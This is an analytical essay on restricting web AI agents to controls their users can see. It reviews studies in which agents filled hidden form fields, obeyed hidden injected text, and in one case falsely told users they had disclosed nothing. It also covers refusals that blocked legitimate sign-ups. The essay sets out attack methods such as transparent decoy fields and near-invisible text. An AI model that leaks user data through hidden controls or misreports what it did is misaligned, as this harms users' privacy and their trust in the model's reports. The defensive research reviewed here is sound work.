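# Limiting AI agents to actions their users can see

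## How agents read a web page and what their users see

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate websites for someone. It reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and moves from site to site, often in accounts its user has already logged into. Some agents are part of a browser (Perplexity's Comet), some are added to an existing browser (Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome), and some control an ordinary browser from outside (the framework Browser Use). An agent's principal is the person it acts for, who is usually also the user, the person at the screen.

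Many AI agents work with a web page's underlying structure rather than what the browser displays, so they can read and change things that someone watching the screen would never see. One response is a visible-only rule, which requires an agent to act only through elements its user can see. The rule is meant to let a person watching the screen catch a mistake or an attack before it does damage.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that a browser waits for a click or keystroke before it lets a site open a pop-up, asks the user before a site may use the camera, and shows the site's origin in the address bar. These safeguards assume that the user performs each action and sees each page, which is no longer true when an agent operates the browser. A visible-only rule tries to restore part of that assumption.

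### From page structure to pixels

A site sends the browser HTML for content, CSS for appearance and JavaScript for behaviour. The browser turns these into a picture in roughly the steps that Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* describes for Chrome. It first parses the HTML into a tree of objects, with an entry for each heading, paragraph, box and button. This tree is the page structure, or DOM (Document Object Model), and scripts can add to it or rewrite it at any time. The browser then works out a style for every element and uses the styles to compute a layout, which sets each element's position and size. Next it decides the order in which to paint the elements, so that overlapping ones stack correctly. Finally, it turns the result into pixels, which are the rendered page.

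Some elements in the DOM don't appear on screen. An element with the style "display: none" gets no place in the layout, while one with "visibility: hidden" gets a place that the browser leaves blank. Others may be thousands of pixels beyond the edge of the page, where the user can't scroll to them, or underneath something else. A style sheet can also insert text that appears on screen but has no entry in the DOM.

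Browsers also build an accessibility tree from the DOM. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, part of Mozilla's reference documentation for web developers, explains that this tree gives screen readers and other assistive technology a description of the page's elements, including a name for each. The tree can differ from what is on screen. *Hiding and updating content*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, describes a common technique in which developers position text off screen so that screen readers announce it but sighted visitors don't see it. That text stays in the accessibility tree. Developers can also use the "aria-hidden" attribute to remove content from the tree while leaving it visible on the page. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, includes a case in which an undisplayed heading is absent from the tree but still supplies the name of a heading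 that is present.

### A newsletter form

Suppose a user asks an agent to sign up for a newsletter. The page shows a box for an email address and a Subscribe button. The form also contains three items the user can't see: a phone number box that the site has placed far off screen, a postal address box with its display switched off, and a security token.

A form field that users can't see isn't necessarily malicious. Some sites add one as a "honeypot", a trap for spam bots. *How to Build HTML Forms Right* explains that a real person would never fill it in, so anything that does is probably a machine. The field may also be left over from a template, or the site's owner may want more data than they are willing to ask for openly, and the form looks the same in every case.

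The token helps a site reject forged requests. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* describes an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as the visitor's bank. The browser attaches the visitor's login cookie, so the bank treats the request as genuine. To prevent this, a site can put an unpredictable value, the token, into its own forms and accept only requests that return it. The value usually sits in a hidden input. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="hidden"&gt; HTML attribute value*, this type of form field is completely invisible on the rendered page and is sent to the site with the rest of the form.

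| Part of the form | Rendered page | Accessibility tree | DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email box | yes | yes | yes |
| Phone box, positioned off screen | no | yes | yes |
| Address box, "display: none" | no | no | yes |
| Security token, hidden input | no | no | yes |

The phone box, the address box and the token are hidden elements, meaning they are in the page structure but the user cannot see them. Someone who signs up by hand unknowingly but harmlessly submits the token and two empty boxes. But an agent might put the user's phone number in one of those boxes.

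### What an agent receives and can act on

Nearly all web agents run the same loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as alternating between observing and acting. The agent observes the current page, the model chooses an action based on the task, the software applies that action to the live page, and the agent observes the result. Agents differ in what each observation contains and in how they locate the target of an action.

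A screenshot agent sees a page only as an image of the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which lets developers connect the Claude models to a desktop, works this way. The model can ask for a screenshot or a close-up of one region, click at a given pixel position, drag, scroll, type and press keys. On the newsletter page, it gets an image of one box and one button. The phone box doesn't appear anywhere on the screen, so the model can't click it. The model might still reach it with the keyboard, because pressing Tab moves the cursor from field to field in the page's own order, which can include off-screen boxes.

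A page-structure agent receives text. In principle this could be the whole DOM, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that *Building Browser Agents* (2025)

The simplest option is to give the agent the raw DOM, but this quickly becomes impractical on realistic sites, so snapshots of the accessibility tree are preferable. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, gives each element an identifier. The model replies with an action and an identifier, and the harness performs the action on that element regardless of its position on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button below the visible part of the page. A vision-based agent may have to scroll before it can choose the button, while an agent reading a structure that includes off-screen elements may consider it straight away. On the newsletter form, a plain accessibility-tree snapshot would list the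 email and phone boxes next to each other as the same kind of text box. The full DOM would also include the address box and the token.

Mixed agents receive both the accessibility tree and screenshots. Many sites are only partly accessible, which leaves gaps in the tree that a screenshot can fill. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* is a current example. Its model can request a screenshot or a text version of the tree, in which each line gives an element's role (such as "textbox"), name and reference number. It can click by reference or by pixel position, and it can set a form field's value directly, without clicking or typing. Anthropic recommends references wherever the tree is usable, because they still work when the layout shifts and can reach controls that are hard to click with a pointer. This helps with ordinary work, but it could also let an agent reach the phone box.

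By default, the tool's page-reading function should return only visible elements, with an option to include those outside the window. But Anthropic relies on each developer's code to apply that convention, so the code determines what counts as visible. Another option, off by default, lets the model run JavaScript with the page's full privileges, which would give it access to every item in the newsletter form.

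What the user sees depends on where the agent runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between agents that work in the user's own browser, with its logins, agents that open a clean browser on the same machine, and agents that work in a remote, isolated browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* describes actions running in a visible window in real time. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the agent's side panel stays open next to the page and starts in a mode where Claude works continuously, pausing only when something needs approval. The user can therefore watch the rendered page, but may not do so. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison thought the main defence appeared to be a user who watched the agent carefully and constantly. Atlas, which OpenAI has since shut down, used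 accessibility labels to interpret pages, so even a careful user would have seen a different version of the page from the one the agent read.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in content an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which text typed into a website passes for a database command. Developers can prevent the older attack by submitting input in a way that the database can never interpret as a command. Language models only predict the next token and have no such boundary between data and instructions, and the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. Iqbal cites hidden instructions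 in Reddit posts and comments that led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and scans browser output for them, but still advises developers to keep human confirmation for actions that change an account.

### Three things that can be hidden

"Hidden" can describe an instruction the agent reads, a control it acts on, or an effect of its actions. Any one of these can be hidden while the others are visible, and much confusion about visibility comes from failing to distinguish them.

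A hidden instruction to also subscribe the user to a paid plan might be written in white text on a white background. An agent may obey it using only visible buttons. The phone box is a hidden control, and it can cause trouble without a hidden instruction, since an agent trying to be thorough might fill in every box on its list. Researchers have measured how often agents do this. A page with nothing concealed on it can still have hidden effects. For example, a user might subscribe through the visible button, and the site might pass the email address to an advertiser without telling the user.

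*AgentTell* (2026) reports an experiment on effects of this last kind. An event website let users register through one of several organisations, including the user's trade union, or without any organisation. The user had asked the agent to keep the union affiliation private. Agents that had read the affiliation on another site still chose the union's option in 90.3% of sessions, revealing the affiliation to the event site. The page contained no injected instruction, and the agents disclosed the affiliation by pressing an ordinary button. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final response falsely told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

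The visible-only rule limits which controls an agent can use. It would stop an agent from typing into the hidden phone box, whether the agent was following a hidden instruction or just being thorough. The agent could still read hidden text, and the rule doesn't limit what a site does with data entered in a visible box.

The rule should restrict what the agent itself selects, sets or presses, and let the browser send whatever it would have sent for a person. Pressing Subscribe, for example, also sends the security token, which the user cannot see, and a rule against that would break many ordinary forms.

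### The argument for the rule

Why should confining an agent to visible controls make it safer? The case depends on a person being able to step in, and it needs at least these premises:

1. Software can tell which elements the page displays to the user.
2. The agent acts through those elements and no others.
3. The display does not change between the check and the action.
4. The user notices what is on the screen and what the agent is doing there.
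5. Any description of the action that the user sees, in a request for approval for instance, matches the action the agent performs.
6. The harm appears on screen in time for the user to stop it.

If all six hold, a user who is willing to intervene can prevent the harm. Each can fail while the other five hold. Jiang and colleagues show an advertisement loading late on the Forbes homepage and partly covering the spot where a reader would click. An agent that had already chosen that spot could click the advertisement instead, even though everything involved was visible. Human users have long faced a deliberate version of this called clickjacking, where a page tricks a person into clicking a different control from the one they intended. On the newsletter form, the agent might tick a visible box agreeing to marketing calls while the user is reading email. The request for approval might mention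 only the newsletter when the button also starts a paid subscription. Or the sign-up might go exactly as the user wished, and the site might sell the address a month later.

A screenshot agent nearly satisfies premises 1 and 2 by design, because the image it receives is the rendered page. This doesn't help it satisfy the other four premises.

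## When a page element counts as visible

The first premise was that software can tell which elements a page displays. The harness of a page-structure agent has to work this out from styles and positions, and someone first has to decide what "visible" means. The word has at least five senses, each stricter than the one before:

1. Present: the element is in the page structure.
2. Drawn: the browser gives it a place in the layout, and its styles let it show.
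3. In the window: at least part of it lies in the area of the page now on screen.
4. Unobstructed: nothing opaque lies on top of that part.
5. Legible: what remains is big enough, and distinct enough from its background, for a person to make out.

The newsletter form's security token and the address box with its display switched off are visible only in the first sense. The phone box counts as drawn, but the layout places it outside any window. The email box may pass all five tests or fail the third until the user scrolls down.

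### What software can check

Reading the tree is enough to check the first sense of visibility. For the second, browsers provide a function called checkVisibility. A developer copied its steps into *Password Manager detects and saves the password with a blank username*, a report on Firefox's public bug tracker. The function returns "false" if the element has no box in the layout, or if something containing it has the style "content-visibility: hidden", which stops the browser from drawing the contents. The programmer can also have it check for an opacity of exactly zero and for "visibility: hidden". A completely transparent button counts as visible unless the programmer requests the opacity check. Even with both optional checks, a button at 1% opacity counts as visible, and the function doesn't check where the button is or whether anything covers it.

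An element's position is easy to compute because the browser provides its rectangle relative to the window. But checking only whether that rectangle falls inside the window treats a Subscribe button just below the bottom edge the same as a phone number field thousands of pixels to the left. To distinguish such cases, the crawler in *Fill in the Blanks* (Lin, Ilia and Polakis, 2020), a study of browser autofill, scrolled each field into view and checked again. If the field was still out of sight, the crawler scrolled further up and down, because navigation bars, banners and advertisements often cover a field temporarily.

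To check whether an element is covered, a script can query the browser for the topmost element at a given point. Lin and colleagues' browser extension does this at the centre of each field, which is quick but doesn't show whether the rest of the field is covered.

Whether a page element counts as legible depends on thresholds. In *Leaky Autofill* (2024), Fu and Wang found that the visibility function in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Edge, mainly checks whether a field measures at least 10 pixels. A size check can also miss visible text. A test for Firefox's page-text extractor, published on Searchfox, treats text inside a zero-sized container as visible because the text can overflow its container. An opacity threshold is hard to set because people's eyesight differs. In Mozilla's *Username and password autofill will fill out hidden form fields*, a developer points out that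 probably nobody could see a field at an opacity of 0.001, while at 0.1 it might be invisible to some users and not others. Comparing pixels instead of styles wouldn't remove that difficulty.

### Browser autofill

Long before AI agents existed, browser autofill was filling in fields that users couldn't see. When a user clicks one field and picks a stored profile, the browser fills in all the other fields it recognises. It infers what each field is for from the name, placeholder text and other attributes the site supplies.

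When Lin and colleagues tested six browsers, Chrome skipped text boxes styled with "display: none" or "visibility: hidden". It filled boxes that were transparent, covered, off screen or shrunk to nothing, and it didn't check whether drop-down menus were hidden. Firefox filled hidden boxes of every kind, relying on a notice to the user listing the types of data it was about to enter. Chrome therefore checked part of the second sense of "visible", while Firefox checked only the first. On the newsletter form, Chrome would have disclosed the phone number, and Firefox would have disclosed the postal address as well.

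In late 2019, the researchers visited the 100,000 most popular websites and followed the links from each home page. Firefox filled in forms on 21,589 sites and filled at least one hidden field on 5,295 of them (24.5%). Chrome filled hidden fields on 1,843 of the 31,621 sites where it filled in forms (5.8%). Most of the hidden fields that Firefox filled had their display switched off, which is the easiest case to detect. The true counts are probably higher, since the crawler couldn't log in or reach forms deeper in a site.

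Mozilla's *[Form Autofill] Invisible fields should be ignored for detecting the fields correctly* includes Lin and colleagues' breakdown of what the hidden fields collected in Firefox, with 1,345 cases for first names, 1,006 for phone numbers, 737 for the first line of an address and 648 for email addresses. In Chrome, 15 sites obtained the expiry date of the user's credit card. A site can read such values as soon as the browser enters them, even if the user never presses Submit. Lin and colleagues also showed that a page could work out a stored phone or card number while Chrome was previewing it, before the user had agreed to fill in anything.

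In most cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a site meant to collect data through its hidden fields. On 27 sites they found code from one marketing company that showed a newsletter box for an email address and hid two more for the first and last name. A comment in the code urged developers not to delete the hidden fields, and the form sent its contents straight to the marketing company. Another 272 of the Chrome sites had a matching visible field for every hidden one, so the hidden fields may have been honeypots, meant to detect bots that filled them in. If so, autofill made them unreliable, because it filled them in for real people too. Some people couldn't register for this reason.

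Firefox's notice didn't solve the problem, because it had only five broad labels. For example, the *US News* website showed a ZIP code field but hid a street address field, and the label "address" covered both. On 650 sites, 12.3% of those where Firefox filled hidden fields, a hidden field collected something more specific than any visible field under the same label. Users could not have discovered these hidden fields by comparing the notice with the form.

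Fu and Wang repeated the exercise in 2024 with 30 password managers, including the ones built into the same six browsers. They hid fields in 15 ways on address, credit card and login forms. Across 1,032 combinations, the password managers filled the hidden field 58.7% of the time. The rate was about 22% for the three most standard ways of hiding a field and 68% for the other twelve. The results were worst on login forms, where five of the six browsers entered a saved password however the page had hidden the field. Safari, the sixth, was a partial exception.

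### Mozilla's argument about invisible forms

In 2007, a user asked for Firefox's password manager to ignore invisible forms. A developer closed the request, *PM Should Ignore Invisible Forms*, as one Mozilla would not fix. The developer argued that a malicious page has endless ways to hide parts of itself, and that a legitimate page might keep a login form hidden until a script reveals it.

Another request, *Firefox should not autofill passwords when the form fields are invisible*, dates from 2016 and was still open in 2026. One commenter called detection "not feasible". The commenter argued that there are thousands of ways to hide a form, and that a page could also show one, wait for the browser to fill it, copy the password and remove the form within milliseconds. The commenter proposed filling nothing until the user clicks on the form. Matthew N., a Mozilla developer, expected an arms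 race and some slowdown. He thought the browser would also need a minimum display time, or attackers would show fields too briefly for anyone to notice. Someone else asked whether it helps users to be able to see a site stealing their password.

The same developer told Lin's co-author Panagiotis Ilia that if Firefox refused to fill fields with an opacity of 0, malicious sites would switch to 0.01, and Mozilla would be playing "whack-a-mole". Ilia replied that a sensible check would use a threshold, perhaps 0.1, above which people would notice the field.

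I think the pessimists are right about pages built to beat the check, because the page's author can study the check and needs to find only one gap. No threshold helps with the form that disappears after the browser fills it, either. The evidence is more encouraging for most websites, which aren't trying to beat the check. The password manager Bitwarden checks an element's styles, its position and whether something covers it. In Fu and Wang's tests, it refused to fill address and card fields under 14 of the 15 hiding methods. Lin and colleagues inspected 140 pages by hand and found that all 282 fields their software had called hidden were hidden, while it had wrongly flagged six of the 546 visible ones. They found no hidden field that it had missed, but this result is weaker than it looks because they drew the sample from pages where the software had already detected something.

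The time these checks take also seems manageable. Lin and colleagues' extension took about 13 milliseconds per page. The developers of KeePassXC, another password manager, told Fu and Wang that a comprehensive check could be very slow, and Firefox's developers were cautious too. Dimi's patch in *Replace checking hidden and display:none in formautofill visibility check with element.checkVisibility API* ran the browser's visibility test only on forms with fewer than 200 eligible fields. Yet when Firefox later began ignoring invisible text boxes, Mozilla's automated tests recorded improvements of up to 19% on parts of a speed benchmark.

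By early 2024 Firefox was skipping invisible fields when it autofilled address and card forms, which broke some forms on legitimate websites. A site might draw its own menu of provinces, for example, and store the choice in an invisible field behind it. Mozilla therefore removed the filter in version 125, as *Do not use visiblity to filter out elements for autofilling* records. Developers restored it in version 133 for text boxes but not for drop-down menus, according to *Ignore invisible &lt;input&gt; while running formautofill heuristics*. Fu and Wang tested version 125, so their finding that Firefox filled every kind of hidden field reflects the period between the two changes.

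Passwords remain the harder case. A Mozilla developer warned that skipping hidden login fields would probably break sites such as Google's, which spread a login over several pages. Bitwarden can tell hidden password fields from visible ones but fills the hidden ones when it finds no visible ones, and it gave Fu and Wang a similar reason for doing so.

Chrome took a different approach. In 2011 a Chrome developer asked for a way to recognise undisplayed fields, and the discussion at WebKit, the browser engine Chrome then used, settled on checking whether a field can receive the keyboard cursor. The developer reasoned that a browser shouldn't fill in a field that the user couldn't fill in by hand. Chromium's source code now records separately whether each field can take the cursor and whether it is visible, and it never treats a hidden input, such as the security token, as autofillable. But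 the cursor test checks only whether a user can operate a field, so the off-screen phone box could pass it, since pressing Tab may reach the box.

### Hard cases for a visible-only rule

Unlike autofill, an agent can take several steps, which makes some of the awkward cases easier to handle. The security token is hardly a problem, since the agent can leave it for the browser to send.

When content is collapsed, the agent should open it first, as a person would, and the harness should then check visibility again. The login page of the payment service Alipay opened on a QR code, with the name and password boxes behind a second tab. When a Firefox developer ran checkVisibility on the two boxes, it returned "false" for both as the page loaded and "true" after the developer switched tabs. A Bitwarden user, in the forum thread *Add option to allow filling fields that aren't visible*, described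 a login page where a Details button revealed a field for the user's role in the application. If a harness checked each page only on loading, the agent could never use these fields. Counting everything that might be revealed would exclude almost nothing, because a script can reveal any element.

Chrome Story (2026) described a change to Gemini in Chrome that goes partway towards this. The agent clicks the first field it plans to fill, which can reveal hidden fields. Google intended the change to make autofill more reliable and had not yet enabled it in June 2026.

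Content one scroll away can be treated the same way. The agent scrolls to the Subscribe button and then presses it, which takes an extra step but also moves the page for anyone watching. The phone box never comes into view however far the agent scrolls, so scrolling distinguishes it from the button without anyone having to guess the site's motives.

File-upload controls are harder to classify because many sites hide the browser's plain button and show a styled one that activates it. Brown (2015) describes the same technique for checkboxes, where the developer makes the real checkbox transparent so that it still works from the keyboard. An older version of Chromium's autofill code exempted drop-down menus from its check because sites sometimes keep the real menu for accessibility but hide it behind a better-looking one. In all these cases the user can see a control and knows roughly what it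 does, but the element that holds the value is hidden. On one page, Lin and colleagues' software wrongly flagged four transparent fields that the developer had covered with visible decorations.

One answer is to include a transparent or offscreen input if a visible element labels it. WebKit's developers adopted this rule in April 2026, in a change called *[AutoFill Debugging] Include transparent or offscreen inputs*. Related patches under the same heading deal with extracting text from web pages. The rule covers the upload button, but the site supplies the labels and could attach a visible one to a field that collects something else. It would be safer for the agent to click the styled button and let the browser pass the click on to the hidden input. The agent then does only what the user could have done with a mouse, and the user has a chance to see the box become ticked or the file's name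 appear.

Labels meant for screen readers raise a different problem because they are text, not controls. A button might show only a magnifying glass and have the word "Search" positioned off screen. The agent may press the button because it is visible, and can use the hidden word to learn what the button does. But if the hidden word is "Search" and the picture is a shopping basket, the agent and the user will expect different results. The visible-only rule doesn't prevent this mismatch, since both the button and the click are visible.

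### Users who cannot see the page

For a blind user, these five senses of "visible" are mostly the wrong test. A screen reader presents the accessibility tree, which includes the newsletter's phone box. A blind user could therefore hear the box and fill it in, while a sighted user would see nothing there. The opposite happens with a button that the developer has removed from the tree but left on the page.

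In a 2011 WebKit discussion, a reviewer mentioned that accessibility specialists wanted some content to accept the keyboard cursor even though nobody could see it, because it stood in for a drawing on the page. The Chrome developer answered that if users could type into such a field, the browser probably should fill it. By that reasoning, an agent working for a blind user should keep to the controls that the screen reader presents. An agent that works from screenshots would then lose its advantage, because a screenshot doesn't show what this user perceives. The user would also find it harder to keep up with the agent, since a screen reader announces one thing at a time and an agent may fill six boxes in a second.

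Sighted users don't all have the same view either. Someone with poor eyesight may enlarge the page until only a corner of it fits on the screen. An agent in a remote browser has its own window, and many sites change their layout to fit the window's width, so a menu that is open in the agent's window may be hidden behind an icon on the user's phone. If the service streams the agent's window to the user, the harness should judge visibility by the streamed picture, at the size the user receives it. Without a stream, the user can't see any of the controls in the agent's window.

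The right page may be on the screen while the user is away from the computer. If "visible" means visible to this user now, every button on the page is hidden, and the agent must stop until the user comes back. Software would have to track the user's eyes to apply this rule. If "visible" means visible to a typical user who looked, software can get much closer to an answer, but the typical user presumably has good eyesight, a full-sized window and no screen reader, unlike some actual users.

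I would combine the two. An element is visible if this particular user, with the display or screen reader they are using when the agent acts, could perceive and operate it if they were paying attention. The harness then has to know what the user's device is presenting, but not where the user is looking. The element also has to stay there long enough to notice, which rules out a field that flashes up for a few milliseconds. While the user is in the kitchen, the agent must still leave the phone box alone, but it can press Subscribe even though the user isn't there to stop it.

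## Agents that fill in fields the user cannot see

Researchers have found agents filling in hidden fields, either because they followed instructions in hidden text or because they were being thorough. Developers have focused mostly on the first problem, so an agent that is very good at ignoring hidden instructions may still enter a phone number in a field its user can't see.

### The Ghost Field study

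The most direct evidence comes from *AI, Fill This Form* (2026), in which dos Santos, Terada and colleagues describe an attack they call Ghost Field Exfiltration. ("Exfiltration", in security, means moving data out to someone who shouldn't have it.) The user sees a box for an email address and a submit button, but the page also contains hidden boxes for other data. The page contains no text meant to redirect the agent. When the user asks the agent to fill in the form, it fills in the hidden boxes too.

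The researchers used AI to generate 100 such pages. Each imitated one of five kinds of site (government, finance, news, technology jobs or cryptocurrency) and had hidden boxes for one of five kinds of data, with four pages for each combination of site and data. The pages used five methods to hide boxes, such as making a box almost transparent, shrinking it to zero size or putting it behind something else. All five should go undetected by the browser's checkVisibility function.

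The researchers then ran every page by hand in Claude in Chrome, once with each of three models, for 300 runs in total. In each run they gave the agent made-up personal data, followed by a link to the page and a request to fill it in. The extension was in a mode the paper calls "act without question", so it didn't stop to ask for approval.

With Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, the agent disclosed all the information requested in the hidden fields in 64% of runs, compared with 27% for Sonnet 4.6 and 19% for Opus 4.6. The paper reports the other outcomes only as totals and an average severity score, but the following counts can be calculated from them.

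| Outcome, in runs out of 100 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled every hidden box | 64 | 27 | 19 |
| Filled some hidden boxes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Filled only the visible box | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Refused | 19 | 49 | 63 |

The first row comes from the paper. The other rows are a reconstruction that assumes the paper's "blocked" column counts refusals and that no run crashed. The reconstruction reproduces the published average scores exactly. It also implies that the agent warned the user in about a third of the full leaks on Haiku and Sonnet, but these warnings were little use because the page already had the data.

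A user who wants a newsletter would presumably prefer the third row, where the agent enters only the email address. No model did this in as many as a quarter of its runs, and the largest did it least often. The larger models leaked less because they refused the whole task more often. Refusing is a good result on a page built to steal data. But many legitimate sites have a forgotten field in their forms, and refusing there just means that the user doesn't get the newsletter.

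### Recognising the data or recognising the trick

The leak rate depended heavily on what the hidden boxes asked for:

| Model | Personal identification | Professional details | Location | Infrastructure secrets, such as API keys | Cryptocurrency assets, such as wallet recovery phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
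| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Dos Santos and colleagues infer from this pattern that the models recognise sensitive kinds of data but not hidden fields. The hiding methods were spread evenly across the pages, so a model that noticed the fields were hidden should have withheld a home address as well as a private key. Sonnet and Opus never entered the keys but often entered the address. The researchers therefore want a check for fields missing from the rendered page before a form is submitted.

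The kind of data also seems to have set off refusals in an experiment where nothing was hidden. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in a job application from a folder of the applicant's documents. In one version of the task, Sonnet 4.6 refused to continue in four of ten runs after noticing that the documents contained sensitive personal information.

The inference is plausible, but the Ghost Field study can't establish it. A request for a wallet recovery phrase looks wrong on a sign-up page even when the box is visible, so the models may have been judging whether the request suited the page. The study lacks a comparison with pages that display the same boxes. If the leak rates were the same on those pages, hiding the boxes made no difference to the models, which is roughly what the authors believe. If the rates were higher, the models must have noticed something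 about the hiding. The paper also doesn't break down its results by hiding method. One method uses an attribute that removes content from the accessibility tree, so a breakdown might have shown which version of the page the agent was reading.

For Opus and Sonnet, the leak rate also depended on how the user supplied the data. The researchers opened a PDF in the browser, gave the agent a link, or pasted the data into the chat. Haiku leaked at a similar, high rate each way. Opus leaked everything in 39% of runs when the data was pasted into the chat and in under 12% for each of the other routes. Sonnet leaked in 45% of the chat runs. The paper gives under 12% for Sonnet's other routes too, but they would have to average about 18% to produce its overall rate of 27%.

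The paper suggests that a model treats being handed data directly as permission to use it. Another possibility is that a model that has learned to expect theft may see it in carrying data from one page to another, but see copying from the chat as ordinary work. Either way, many people would naturally take the riskiest route, which is to paste their details into the chat and ask the agent to fill in the form.

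### How far the figures reach

Each cell in the table of data types is based on 20 runs. Opus leaked location data in eight runs and personal identification in five, a difference that chance could easily produce. A cell with zero leaks also doesn't show that a model never leaks that type of data, because a model that gave away API keys in 10% of runs would still have about a one in eight chance of leaking none in 20 runs. The overall differences between Haiku and the two larger models are much too big to be due to chance.

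Another limit is that the pages may resemble one another more than real forms do, because an AI model made all of them and each has the same visible part. A real thief would presumably try several designs and keep the one that worked best, which would raise the rates. A real form might also show ten boxes and hide one, and nobody knows whether that would make an agent more or less likely to fill in the hidden one.

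The mode may matter most. Unless the user opts out, the extension asks before high-risk actions such as sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Someone using the ordinary mode might have been able to stop some of these leaks, depending on what the approval request told them. The Ghost Field figures are best read as measuring what the model does when nobody intervenes.

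All three models also come from one company, and dos Santos and colleagues call for tests of other vendors' extensions.

### When the hidden box comes with an instruction

In an earlier experiment on different models, *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combined a hidden box with hidden text about the box. The experiment tested SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. First, the model sees only a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the recipient box. Then it also receives the page's HTML and picks the element that fits the description.

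The Environmental Injection Attack adds a completely transparent element to a genuine page, with text that identifies it as the right place to enter, for example, the recipient's name. Researchers tested the attack on saved copies of real websites, at 177 steps where the agent was about to enter personal data. An agent using GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, typed the data into the false element at up to 70% of those steps.

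That was the best result among 24 combinations of design and position for this model. It came from a close copy of the genuine box, placed just above the original in the page structure. The same copy at the very end of the page worked at only 4% of steps, and the three designs averaged between 38% and 45%. The attack never worked at more than 16% of steps on a much smaller model, but mostly because that model was too weak at the task, completing only 10% of steps correctly with no attack.

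The researchers then tried to steal the user's whole request, which might reveal where someone was flying, when, and under what email address. This never worked with fully transparent elements. The first stage, which decides what to type, saw only a screenshot without the hidden text, so it still planned to type a name or an email address. When the researchers raised the text to 20% opacity, making it faintly visible in the screenshot, GPT-4V leaked the full request at up to 16% of steps. The other two models still never did.

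Hidden text could therefore change where this agent typed but not what it typed, because the agent saw only a screenshot of the page when it planned and had the HTML when it chose an element. On the newsletter form, an agent built like this would have no reason to plan on typing a phone number, since the screenshot shows no field for one. It might still type the email address into an invisible copy of the email box.

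This also limits the advantage of screenshot agents. Giving the agent only screenshots would have defeated the transparent elements at both stages, but not the text at 20% opacity, which a model can read and a person may well overlook.

Watching the agent might not have helped much. Some of the false elements left an odd gap on the page that an attentive user could have spotted, but the attack also succeeded on four of the five pages the researchers had prepared so that the change was almost impossible to see. After the attack, the agent carried on with its task much as before. The data left the page about a second after the agent stopped typing, so a check that ran only when the agent pressed Submit would have come too late.

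Warning the model in advance made almost no difference either. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because the injected line reads like ordinary guidance. Web forms are full of text telling people what to put where, and an agent that ignored all of it couldn't complete the form.

### Over-completing a form

Following an instruction and over-completing a form can be a little hard to distinguish, because an ordinary label such as "Phone number" can be read as an instruction to enter one. The difference is whether the text is meant to change the agent's task. Hidden text that tells an agent to forward the user's email gives it a new task, while an agent that fills in a hidden phone box is doing its original task too thoroughly.

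*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on which checks catch AI agents posing as human survey respondents. Nine agents took the survey 40 times each in early 2026. The survey included a fully transparent checkbox labelled "Please confirm that you have read this" and six pieces of hidden text, three telling the agent to write about something irrelevant and three telling it to reveal its prompt. The same runs therefore measured both whether agents fill in fields that users cannot see and whether they follow hidden instructions.

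| Agent | What it received | Ticked the invisible box | Obeyed the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Agent | screenshots and HTML | 3% | never |
| Perplexity Comet | screenshots and HTML | 15% | never |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | screenshots and HTML | 58% | never |
| Browser Use | screenshots and HTML | 100% | once |
| Five models on the Nanobrowser framework | page structure only | 50% to 95% | always for one text, never for the other five |

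The commercial agents in the first four rows obeyed hidden text once in 960 chances. But Browser Use ticked the invisible box every time, and Manus ticked it in more than half its runs. An agent that resists hidden instructions can evidently still operate hidden controls.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The prompt told the agents to ignore embedded commands, which would have lowered the figures in the last column. But the same prompt told them to respond only to questions clearly presented to them, and many ticked the box anyway. Ticking it also disclosed no information, so an agent might reasonably have been less careful with it than with a bank account number.

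Receiving a screenshot isn't enough, since the four agents that had one ranged from 3% to 100%. This fits the result for SeeAct. A screenshot protects an agent only if the agent uses it to decide which elements to touch. An agent that works down a list taken from the HTML and uses the screenshot only for context will tick the box. Rilla and colleagues didn't examine how the four agents made their choices, so this explanation is a guess.

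Agents also over-complete forms when nothing is hidden, although concealment takes away the user's chance to notice. Cheong and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on fully visible forms that encouraged extra detail, and measured unauthorised disclosure of about 37% on average. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, found that five models working from screenshots kept filling in optional boxes that the task didn't require. They attributed this to a "completion-oriented bias", a tendency to finish whatever is there.

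In that phone experiment, Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than any other model but came fourth of five on privacy, whereas in the Ghost Field study Opus leaked least. One explanation is that the larger models more readily treat a page as suspicious but are no more restrained when they don't. The reconstructed counts above fit this explanation, since Opus refused most often and was the least likely to fill in the visible box and stop.

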